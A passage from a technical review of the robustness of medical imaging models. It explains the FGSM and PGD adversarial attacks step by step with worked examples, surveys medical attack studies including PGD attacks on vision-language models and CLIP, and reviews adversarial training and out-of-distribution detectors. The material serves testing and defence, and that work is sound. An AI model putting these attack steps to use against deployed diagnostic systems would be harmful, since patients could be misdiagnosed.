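Take an image x with correct class y. The tester wants the change δ that raises the loss L the most, with no pixel moving by more than ε. An exact solution is out of reach for most deep networks, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x with a linear approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i. The tester can now maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Put together, this gives

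δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Every pixel with a non-zero slope uses its whole budget, however small the slope. The attack needs only one gradient calculation per image.

Suppose a model has three pixels as input, with weights (2, −1, 3), and the pixels of one image are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The true class is positive. The score is

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.2,

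which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.55, so the model is right, though only just. The slopes of the loss are −0.45 times the weights, or (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35). With ε = 0.05, FGSM therefore darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, giving (0.15, 0.55, 0.05). The new score is

2 × 0.15 − 1 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.05 = −0.1,

the probability falls to 0.475, and the answer flips to negative. There are eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.05, and this is the only one that makes the score negative.

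For a model like this one, FGSM finds the exact worst case because the slopes keep the same signs however the image changes. In a deep network the signs can change along the way, so one large step may overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. A sixteenfold larger budget therefore caused few extra errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption and found that networks were significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why attacks work, but not against the usefulness of the attack itself. FGSM can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because a more thorough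 search might find errors that FGSM missed.

### PGD: many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that it is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD attacks a single image as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel, so that the search starts somewhere inside the budget.
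2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the image back into the budget. Any pixel now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip each pixel to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Restart from other random points. The model passes on this image only if every run fails to change its answer.

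Steps 2 to 4 make up the usual formula,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection. Say a pixel began at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the pixel has reached 0.525. A step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535, and the projection returns it to 0.53. A variant called the basic iterative method (BIM) leaves out the random start.

In a PGD attack, the number of steps times the step size has to be at least ε, or the attack can't use its full budget. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of the allowed range and have to move 2ε to reach the other. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/10, which is just enough to cover that distance. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, had a budget of 0.01 but took 10 steps of 0.0006, which could move a pixel by only 0.006. On one set of CT images, their model scored 66.3% under FGSM and 77.0% under PGD, so PGD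 looked like the weaker attack even though it is the stronger method.

PGD usually finds a few more errors when it runs with more steps and restarts. Mądry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. The evidence came from small images of digits and objects, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that don't use gradients.

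### Choosing the wrong answer, and attacking outlines

The attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the tester picks a particular wrong class and lowers the loss for that class:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y_target))).

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a model has two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. They differ when a model grades disease on a scale. An untargeted attack on a retinal grading model might succeed by changing "severe" to "moderate", while a targeted one could aim for "no disease". Targeted attacks are harder with many classes, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which kind the tester used.

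The same method works on segmentation models. The tester averages the loss over all pixel predictions, or uses 1 minus a smoothed version of the Dice overlap. One input pixel can influence many output pixels, and its gradient adds up those effects. The sign step and the projection stay the same. For a targeted attack, the tester supplies a false outline, such as an empty one to make a tumour disappear. The tester then reports the Dice score under attack instead of robust accuracy. A low score needs interpretation, because shifting the border of a large organ and erasing a small tumour can mislabel the same number of pixels.

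### The first medical experiments

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial attacks in medicine with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked the classifiers using PGD with 20 iterations and ε = 0.02, or about 5 grey levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1.

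The white-box attacks used gradients from the classifier under attack. For the black-box attacks, the classifier was given images altered using a separately trained network of the same design. In a 2019 follow-up, Ma and colleagues used only white-box attacks, with the same three tasks, the same type of network and a much smaller budget of 1/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
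| Finlayson and colleagues, clean | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box, ε = 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, black-box, ε = 0.02 | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, clean | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM, white-box, ε = 1/255 | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| PGD, white-box, ε = 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

An accuracy of 0% on a two-class task means the attack left every answer wrong, whereas guessing would score about 50% if the classes were equally common. In the white-box tests of Finlayson and colleagues, the attack also raised the models' average confidence to 100%.

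In the skin results, FGSM's single step was a much weaker attack than PGD's many steps. The melanoma classifier kept nearly a third of its accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD with the same perturbation limit.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried a visible attack that pastes a small patch onto the image. They optimised one patch over the whole training set so that it would work on any image, and accuracy fell below 1% in the white-box tests. As a control, they pasted patches made from real images that the model had assigned most strongly to the wrong class. Accuracy then stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image does not explain the drop below 1%.

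When Ma and colleagues cut the budget to 0.3/255, PGD still reduced the chest X-ray classifier to 0.56%. Changes this small are less than half a grey level on either common pixel scale, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would remove them by rounding. At that budget, the experiment measures how steeply the model's output changes around an image. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software had read the file.

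### Were medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models were much easier to attack than models of natural images, for which they said attacks often need a perturbation budget above 8/255. They attributed this partly to the fine biological texture in medical images, which creates larger areas where small changes affect the output. They thought the more important reason was that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image.

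The comparison is uneven because the medical attacks were untargeted, mostly with two classes, while the ImageNet figure came from targeted attacks, which must force one particular label out of a thousand. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet need much smaller changes to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph by altering it by about one grey level, and the FGSM error rates of 63% or more in the survey begin at a budget of 2. At most 37% of those photographs were still classified correctly, compared with 30% of the skin images and under 2% of the retinal photographs and X-rays at a smaller budget. The networks differed, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the retina and chest models really were more fragile and that the gap was much smaller than eightfold.

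Texture can explain only part of that gap, as Ma and colleagues themselves say, since many everyday photographs have complex textures too.

The size explanation is less well supported. Ma and colleagues based it on plots showing that the loss was steep around medical images and flat around natural ones, but they didn't vary the size of the network in those plots. To link excess size to a steep loss, they cite Mądry and colleagues, whose experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Enlarging a network trained only on clean images made it more resistant to one-step attacks, especially at small budgets.

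Later medical results don't show small networks to be safer either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) attacked five networks that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. After ordinary training, MobileNetV2, which is small enough for a phone, fell to 0.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and the much larger ResNet-50 fell to 0.9%. Their review of earlier work lists one study in which simpler medical models were more robust, so the question is still open, but a developer shouldn't expect to solve the problem by choosing a smaller network.

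### Transformers and compressed models

Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbouring regions of an image and combine the results. Many newer models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. It seemed possible that this design would resist attacks better.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared their small transformer, ZACH-ViT, with two other small transformers and ABMIL, which pools evidence from parts of the image without a transformer, on seven medical datasets. Their PGD attack took 10 steps of size ε/4, with the budget ε ranging from 1/255 to 8/255. On average, ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean performance under ordinary corruptions, 23% under FGSM and 18% under PGD, while ABMIL kept 96%, 31% and 30% respectively. But ABMIL had a lower clean score on most datasets, so the share of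 performance kept and the average rank across datasets can favour different models. By average rank, ZACH-ViT came first on clean images, under corruptions and under FGSM, and ABMIL came first under PGD.

Neethunath and colleagues got a similar result with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers. With ordinary training, it had the highest accuracy of the five networks under PGD, but at 15.2% this was still too low for clinical use. Under FGSM, the five networks' accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 65.0%.

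Compressing a model might also affect its robustness. To run a model on a cheap device, developers often quantise it, which means storing its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, using 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected with malaria. Their main model was Swin-Tiny, a transformer that compares image patches within small windows. Quantising it cut its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and barely changed its 98% accuracy.

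Under FGSM, the quantised model scored 68% and the original 15%. Under PGD with 20 steps, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 0.03, the quantised model fell to 0%, as did a standard small transformer and MobileNetV3. Hasan and colleagues argue that rounding obscures the gradient enough to hinder a single-step attack but not an iterative one. That can't be the whole explanation, because their published algorithm takes its gradients from the original, unrounded model in both attacks.

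Their black-box test, which fed Swin-Tiny images altered using MobileNetV3, gave quite different results. Even at a budget of 0.1, the original model kept 82% accuracy and the quantised one 81%. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack had left accuracy between 0.01% and 37.9% with a smaller budget, but their substitute network had the same design as the target. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network may do much worse. The two experiments used different images and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the design, but they show that a black-box result is hard to interpret unless the tester names the substitute model.

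### Vision-language models

To attack a vision-language model with PGD, the tester keeps the question fixed and computes the cross-entropy loss from the probability the model assigns to the words of the correct answer. The gradient passes back through the language part of the model to the pixels, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used 88,995 pairs of medical images and questions from eight types of imaging. It adapted models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families. Models with standard fine-tuning answered 95% of the questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD attacks, which is the score expected from guessing if each question has four options.

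Fime and colleagues studied CLIP, an older model from OpenAI that matches images with short captions. In their set-up, five simulated hospitals trained a shared classifier without exchanging images, an arrangement called federated learning. The part of CLIP that reads the image stayed fixed. With the simplest way of combining the hospitals' updates, plain averaging, the results were:

| Accuracy (%) | Organs on CT | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
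|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.1 | 84.7 | 59.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 77.0 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 64.4 | 20.3 | 0.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 49.1 | 12.4 | 0.1 |

The attacks' steps were too short to cover the budget, so a full attack would probably have lowered accuracy further. Accuracy under attack also depended heavily on how the hospitals combined their updates. With three other methods of combining them, organ accuracy was below 6% at the smallest budget, although one of these methods had scored 76.1% on clean images.

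Fime and colleagues also checked whether their changes to the images would be visible. They counted a change as invisible if the structural similarity index stayed at 0.85 or above. All three datasets met this threshold at ε = 0.01. The kidney cell dataset fell below it at ε = 0.03, with an index of 0.82, and all three did at ε = 0.05, so by this standard the changes in the last row of the table are visible.

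Anyone can download the weights of all these models. Outside testers can't run white-box PGD on commercial models with private weights, so they must rely on black-box attacks or the developer's own tests.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

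where θ stands for the model's weights and δ for any change within the budget. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss on those damaged images falls. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

During training, PGD alters a batch of images, one step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch, and the process repeats with the new weights. The worst change to an image shifts whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the current worst case still gives a direction for adjusting the weights that lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss fall steadily.

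An earlier version of adversarial training used FGSM to generate the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with a loss that weighted clean and attacked images equally, and cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that training on FGSM images with large budgets gave no resistance to PGD, because the network had learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM makes. When they trained with PGD instead, their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD at a budget of 8 grey levels. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training.

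A network's size affects how robust it can be. A robust model has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned only to assign every image to one class.

Neethunath and colleagues trained their five skin-lesion networks with PGD at 2/255 and then attacked them at 4/255:

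| Network | Clean, ordinary training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | PGD, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7 | 82.3 | 78.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 64.7 |
| ResNet50 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 19.9 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 46.1 |

ConvNeXt lost about 5 points of clean accuracy and kept most of the rest under attack. MobileNetV2 lost 15 points but gained very little robustness, and a stronger set of attacks reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Some of the other figures are hard to believe, because an attack that works should never raise accuracy. ResNet50 did better under PGD than on clean images, and under FGSM it scored 82.7%, 22 points above its clean accuracy. With one training run per network and 660 test images, the table is better evidence for the contrast between ConvNeXt and MobileNetV2 than for a full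 ranking.

The loss of clean accuracy is a serious problem in medicine because it affects every patient, whether or not anyone attacks the model. Hasan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a defended malaria model's accuracy on ordinary blood smears drops from 98% to 92%, which would immediately lead to missed infections. Training also takes more computation, by their estimate 5 to 10 times as much, because each update requires several rounds of PGD.

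Adversarial training has produced high scores on some newer medical models. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a vision transformer for skin disease lost much of its accuracy under PGD, but adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images to 90.0%. The study tested only PGD, so the result does not show resistance to other attacks.

Pramana and colleagues extended the method to vision-language models. They first fine-tuned the model on attacked images paired with correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of its written reasoning, as scored by a separate model, while PGD searched for the change to the image that would lower that score the most. The finished model answered 84.45% of questions correctly under PGD, compared with about 25% for models with standard fine-tuning. Models that wrote out their reasoning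 also resisted attacks better than models trained only to give an answer.

Pramana and colleagues added a second defence, randomised smoothing, which is applied after training. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. If the vote is clear enough, there is a mathematical guarantee, with high confidence, that no change below a certain L2 size can alter the result. This is stronger evidence than surviving PGD because it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for a successful attack. However, the method is slow. Hasan and colleagues calculate that with 100 copies their malaria model would need about 10 seconds per image instead of a tenth of a second.

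## Testing whether a model can flag unfamiliar images

Noise and attack tests both start from an image that the model should be able to classify. Hospitals also produce images that a given model cannot classify correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*. Their models sort lung tumours on microscope slides into two types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If a laboratory submits a slide of healthy lung by mistake, both possible answers are wrong, and better accuracy or robustness would not help. The only safe response is to withhold the answer and pass the slide to a pathologist.

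A test set covers only the kinds of image that its makers thought of. Hospitals replace scanners, change protocols, see new diseases and sometimes send the wrong study, so no developer can collect an example of every future problem. Training on more kinds of image only partly solves this. When Di Salvo and colleagues tested on families of corruption kept out of training, more than half of the benefit disappeared. An OOD detector works from a description of the familiar images and flags whatever fits it badly, so it doesn't need a complete list of problems. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because a radiologist then reads the image as they would have without the software.

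### Kinds of unfamiliar image

An image may be unfamiliar because it shows the wrong body part, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, or comes from the wrong modality, such as a CT scan sent to a model trained on MRI. A new scanner, protocol or stain changes how the image looks without changing the right answer, which researchers call a covariate shift. A disease absent from the training data is a semantic shift, because the right answer isn't among the model's classes. Unseen diseases can be especially hard to detect, since the image may come from the usual scanner and differ from familiar ones only in a small lesion.

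Researchers also grade OOD images by difficulty. Near-OOD images resemble the training data in content or style, while far-OOD images usually differ in both. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built a benchmark from 14 datasets in three groups, each based on one classifier:

| Group | Task and familiar images | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Recognise dividing cells on tumour slides | Other scanners | Other cancer types, some from dogs | Cervical cells with a different stain, breast cells drawn by needle |
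| Surgery | Name the instrument in videos of gallbladder operations | Smoke | Other instruments and operations, including surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Brain | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on T1-weighted MRI | T2-weighted MRI (a different contrast setting), another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

The boundaries between these columns are partly a matter of judgement. A patient's CT scan has the same correct diagnosis as their MRI scan, so the usual definition would make CT a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues classed it as near-OOD instead because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so they expected the classifier to be unreliable.

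Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. Their near-OOD images belong to classes left out of training from the same dataset, and their far-OOD images come from other datasets. If a dataset has only two classes, healthy and diseased, the near-OOD images are the diseased ones. A high score then shows that the method can detect disease without labels, which is a different task from flagging unfamiliar images for a diagnostic model that has already learned the disease.

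The difficulty of the test depends largely on which unfamiliar images are used. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in separating 50 brain MRI scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, with a false-positive rate of 2%, which means one MRI scan was wrongly flagged and no unfamiliar image was missed. The paper lists harder cases, such as brain CT and MRI scans with artefacts, as untested. The sample is also small enough that, even with no misses in 50 images, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

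The tissue group in *OpenMIBOOD* shows that difficulty can vary widely within one category. On five sets of near-OOD slides that differed in cancer type and also in scanner or stain, the best method had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher. On two sets that differed in cancer type but came from the same scanner and institute as the training slides, its AUROC was 0.72 and 0.74.

### Scores from the model's output

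An OOD detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's highest softmax probability:

s = 1 − max(p₁, …, p_K),

where K is the number of classes. The less confident the model, the more unfamiliar the image counts as being.

The test needs a small change for a model with a separate sigmoid for each disease. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) used the highest of 15 sigmoid outputs from a chest X-ray model. One output stood for "no finding", because without it a healthy chest would get a low probability for every disease and look unfamiliar. The paper also used the average entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every probability is near 0.5.

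The energy score uses the logits, the raw class scores z₁ to z_K before the softmax:

E = −T log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

where the temperature T is usually 1. A higher energy, meaning one that is less negative, marks an image as more unfamiliar.

Suppose one image produces the logits (4, 1, 0) and another produces (14, 11, 10). For the first image, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top probability is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936, and the energy is −log 58.3 = −4.07. Each logit of the second image is 10 higher, which multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor. That factor cancels out in the softmax, so the top probability is again 0.936, and a detector based on it would treat the two images alike. The energy of the second image, however, is −14.07. If an energy detector's threshold were set at −9 because 95% of familiar images had energies below that value,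 it would flag the first image and accept the second.

The energy score works if training has made the logits higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Nothing guarantees this, and it was false in several of the medical tests described below.

### Scores from the model's features

The layer before the logits turns each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Similar images usually have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

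The Mahalanobis distance compares the features f with the mean μ_c of each class, taking into account how much familiar images vary in each direction:

d² = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Say that two features are uncorrelated and that their variances among familiar images are 4 and 0.25. If a new image is two units from the mean on the first feature, that adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance. The same gap on the second feature adds 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar images hardly ever stray that far. Almughamisi and colleagues used a simpler version with a single mean and no correlations between features, which is numerically more stable when there are many of them.

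A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest set of training features:

s = ‖f − f₍k₎‖,

after scaling each set of features to length 1. It doesn't assume that each class forms one bell-shaped cluster. But the hospital must store the features of the training images, and Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, point out that privacy rules or the size of the data may prevent this.

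The Residual method measures how far the new image extends along the directions in which familiar images barely vary. Another method, ViM, combines that measurement with the energy score.

### Disagreement, reconstruction and diffusion

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. On familiar images they tend to agree because the training data taught them all the same answer, while on other images they may diverge. A common measure is the standard deviation of their M predictions:

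s = √[((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²)/M],

where p̄ is the mean. Predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, have a standard deviation of 0.21. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper version that runs one network several times, with random parts switched off each time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used five such passes in one of their comparison models, which made it about five times slower than a single pass. Either approach fails if all the predictions are wrong in the same way.

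Reconstruction methods train a generative model on familiar images only. The model then rebuilds each new image x as x̂, and the score is an error such as ‖x − x̂‖². The model should rebuild unfamiliar structures badly, but it sometimes reproduces a tumour faithfully, and the detector misses it.

Abdi and colleagues avoid reconstruction by using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They move the image towards pure noise in five steps. At each step t, the network estimates the noise, εₜ, which indicates the direction in which the image would become more typical of the training data. They then compute

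s = ‖Σₜ εₜ‖ + ‖Σₜ ∂εₜ/∂t‖,

leaving out an exponent. The first term adds up the estimates, and the second adds up how fast they change along the way. A separate step records the range of scores among familiar validation images and flags any new image whose score would be improbable there, whether too high or too low.

One diffusion model, trained on bowel tissue, was used for the colour datasets, and another, trained on kidney cells, was used for the greyscale ones. Across all six test datasets, which included those two, the average AUROC was 0.833 on near-OOD images and 0.937 on far-OOD ones. A reconstruction method scored 0.758 and 0.774, and took 940 milliseconds per image, compared with 55 for the first method. Near-OOD scores ranged from 0.646 on kidney cells to 0.921 on bowel tissue. The choice of training images also affected the results. For detecting unfamiliar blood cells, a diffusion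 model trained on bowel tissue had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.597 for one trained on everyday photographs.

Another way to detect unfamiliar images is to estimate the probability of each whole image and flag improbable ones. Abdi and colleagues tested GLOW, a generative model that can calculate this probability exactly. Its average far-OOD AUROC was 0.354, so it usually assigned higher probabilities to images from other datasets than to familiar ones.

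### Setting the threshold and reporting the result

A hospital needs a yes-or-no decision, so the developer has to choose a score threshold for flagging images. The cleanest way to set it is to use only familiar images. Almughamisi and colleagues computed four scores on 400 chest X-rays from their validation set: confidence, entropy, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They set each threshold at the most extreme 5% of that score's values and flagged any image that crossed at least one threshold. Each score therefore flags about 5% of familiar images, and the four together flag between 5% and 20%, or 18.5% if they are independent. A department that takes 200 familiar chest X-rays a day could expect 10 to 40 false alarms daily.

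The AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, but testers often also report a figure for one particular threshold, the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). In the simplest version, the tester sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and reports the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Gutbrod and colleagues instead set it to accept 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

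Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 images, it will flag 9 or 10 of the 10 unfamiliar ones along with about 500 familiar ones, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. In benchmarks, unfamiliar images usually outnumber familiar ones. In the surgery group of *OpenMIBOOD*, the average set of shifted or unfamiliar images is 59 times as large as the set of familiar test images.

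Developers often use some unfamiliar images to choose between scores or adjust their settings. Those images must not reappear in the test, since the detector may do well on them only because it was fitted to them. Gutbrod and colleagues split each unfamiliar dataset into a validation part for tuning and a test part. This keeps the images separate, but both parts contain the same kinds of shift, and a hospital may encounter a kind that nobody used for tuning. Almughamisi and colleagues ran a stricter test in this respect, using 400 limb X-rays that played no part in setting the thresholds. They report that the detector successfully flagged non-chest images.

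A detector's decision also depends on which familiar images the developer happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by repeatedly redrawing the reference images and recomputing the scores. For a detector based on distance to the nearest class mean, the standard deviation of a score is roughly

τ = σ/√n,

where n is the number of reference images in that class and σ is how widely their features spread in the direction of the new image. If the score is s and the threshold t, the chance that a different set of reference images would reverse the decision is about

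Φ(−|s − t|/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When an image's score is 0.2 from the threshold and σ = 2, the chance of a reversal is about 19% if the class has 80 reference images (τ = 0.22) and practically zero if it has 4,693 (τ = 0.03). Those are the sizes of the smallest and largest classes in DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images on which Lee and Kang checked the formula. Other things being equal, decisions about images that resemble a rare disease are therefore the least stable. A stable decision can still be wrong, since the formula measures only the effect of the reference images.

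### What OpenMIBOOD found

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods that a developer can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC of six of them on near-OOD images.

| Method | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
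| Nearest neighbour | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

Scores based on features beat scores based on the model's output, which were close to chance. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted 92% of the near-OOD images on average, while ViM accepted 49% and the best method 12%. On ImageNet's everyday photographs, output-based methods tend to do better than feature-based ones, so a developer who picked a detector from a benchmark of photographs could choose one that works poorly in medical use.

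The output scores failed to flag unfamiliar images because the classifiers were often more confident on them than on familiar ones. When the surgery classifier predicted "grasper" on familiar frames, its average probability was 79%. On frames from robotic surgery in pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data, the average for that prediction was 94%. The features of the new instruments were close to those of graspers, so the classifier put them in that class with high confidence.

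Gutbrod and colleagues give a caveat about the winning method, which measures the Mahalanobis distance at every layer. The early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours. A change of scanner or stain alters these properties, and most of the unfamiliar datasets involved such a change. This is why the method had AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.74 on new cancer types from the original scanner. It also had a tuning advantage because it learned how to weight the layers from validation images that included unfamiliar ones.

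Far-OOD images were not always easier to detect. In the surgery group, ViM's AUROC was 0.81 on near-OOD images but 0.55 on far-OOD images, which showed bowel polyps and cataract operations. The classifier has a "no instrument" class, and it chose that class for the polyp images with more confidence than for familiar frames. It was usually correct, because only 10 of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument. Cases like this support critics who argue that OOD detection has the wrong goal, because a model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly.

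### Comparing each image with the training data

Most detectors rely on a summary of the training data, which may leave out the detail that makes a new image unusual. Wagner and colleagues designed DIsoN to compare each image with the training images themselves, without moving those images to the hospital. For every new image, it trains a network to tell that image apart from the training set:

1. The developer starts with the weights of the diagnostic model, adds a new final layer with two classes, and sends a copy to the hospital.
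2. The hospital trains its copy on the one new image, labelled 1, while the developer trains another copy on the training images, labelled 0.
3. The developer averages the two sets of weights, giving its own a weight of 0.8, and sends the result back.
4. They repeat this until the network has classified the new image correctly at five checks in a row and at least 85% of the training images correctly.

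An unfamiliar image is easy to separate from the rest, so the network needs few training rounds to do it. The number of rounds is the OOD score, and a lower score means a more unfamiliar image. Random cropping and flipping make it harder for the network to memorise the image. In the best version, the developer trains the network only on images of the class the diagnostic model predicted, so a suspected melanoma is compared with other melanomas.

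Wagner and colleagues tested 12 tasks. In three of them, the unfamiliar images contained an object or marking that had been absent from training:

| Unfamiliar feature | DIsoN, AUROC | ViM, AUROC | DIsoN, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker on a chest X-ray | 0.839 | 0.677 | 60.5 |
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | 0.880 | 0.706 | 40.1 |
| Text on a breast ultrasound | 0.666 | 0.565 | 67.9 |

The AUROCs are better than those of all seven other methods, but the false-positive rates are too high for routine use. The other nine tasks came from the tissue group of *OpenMIBOOD*, where DIsoN averaged 0.690 on near-OOD images and 0.983 on far-OOD ones. The near-OOD average was again the best in the comparison, but the comparison left out the all-layer Mahalanobis method, which had averaged 0.918 in the original benchmark.

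DIsoN also takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. Processing 1,000 images one at a time would take 11 to 67 hours, and the developer's server would have to take part in every check. DIsoN might suit a clinic with few, important scans, but a busy X-ray department would need a faster method.

### Changes in scanner settings

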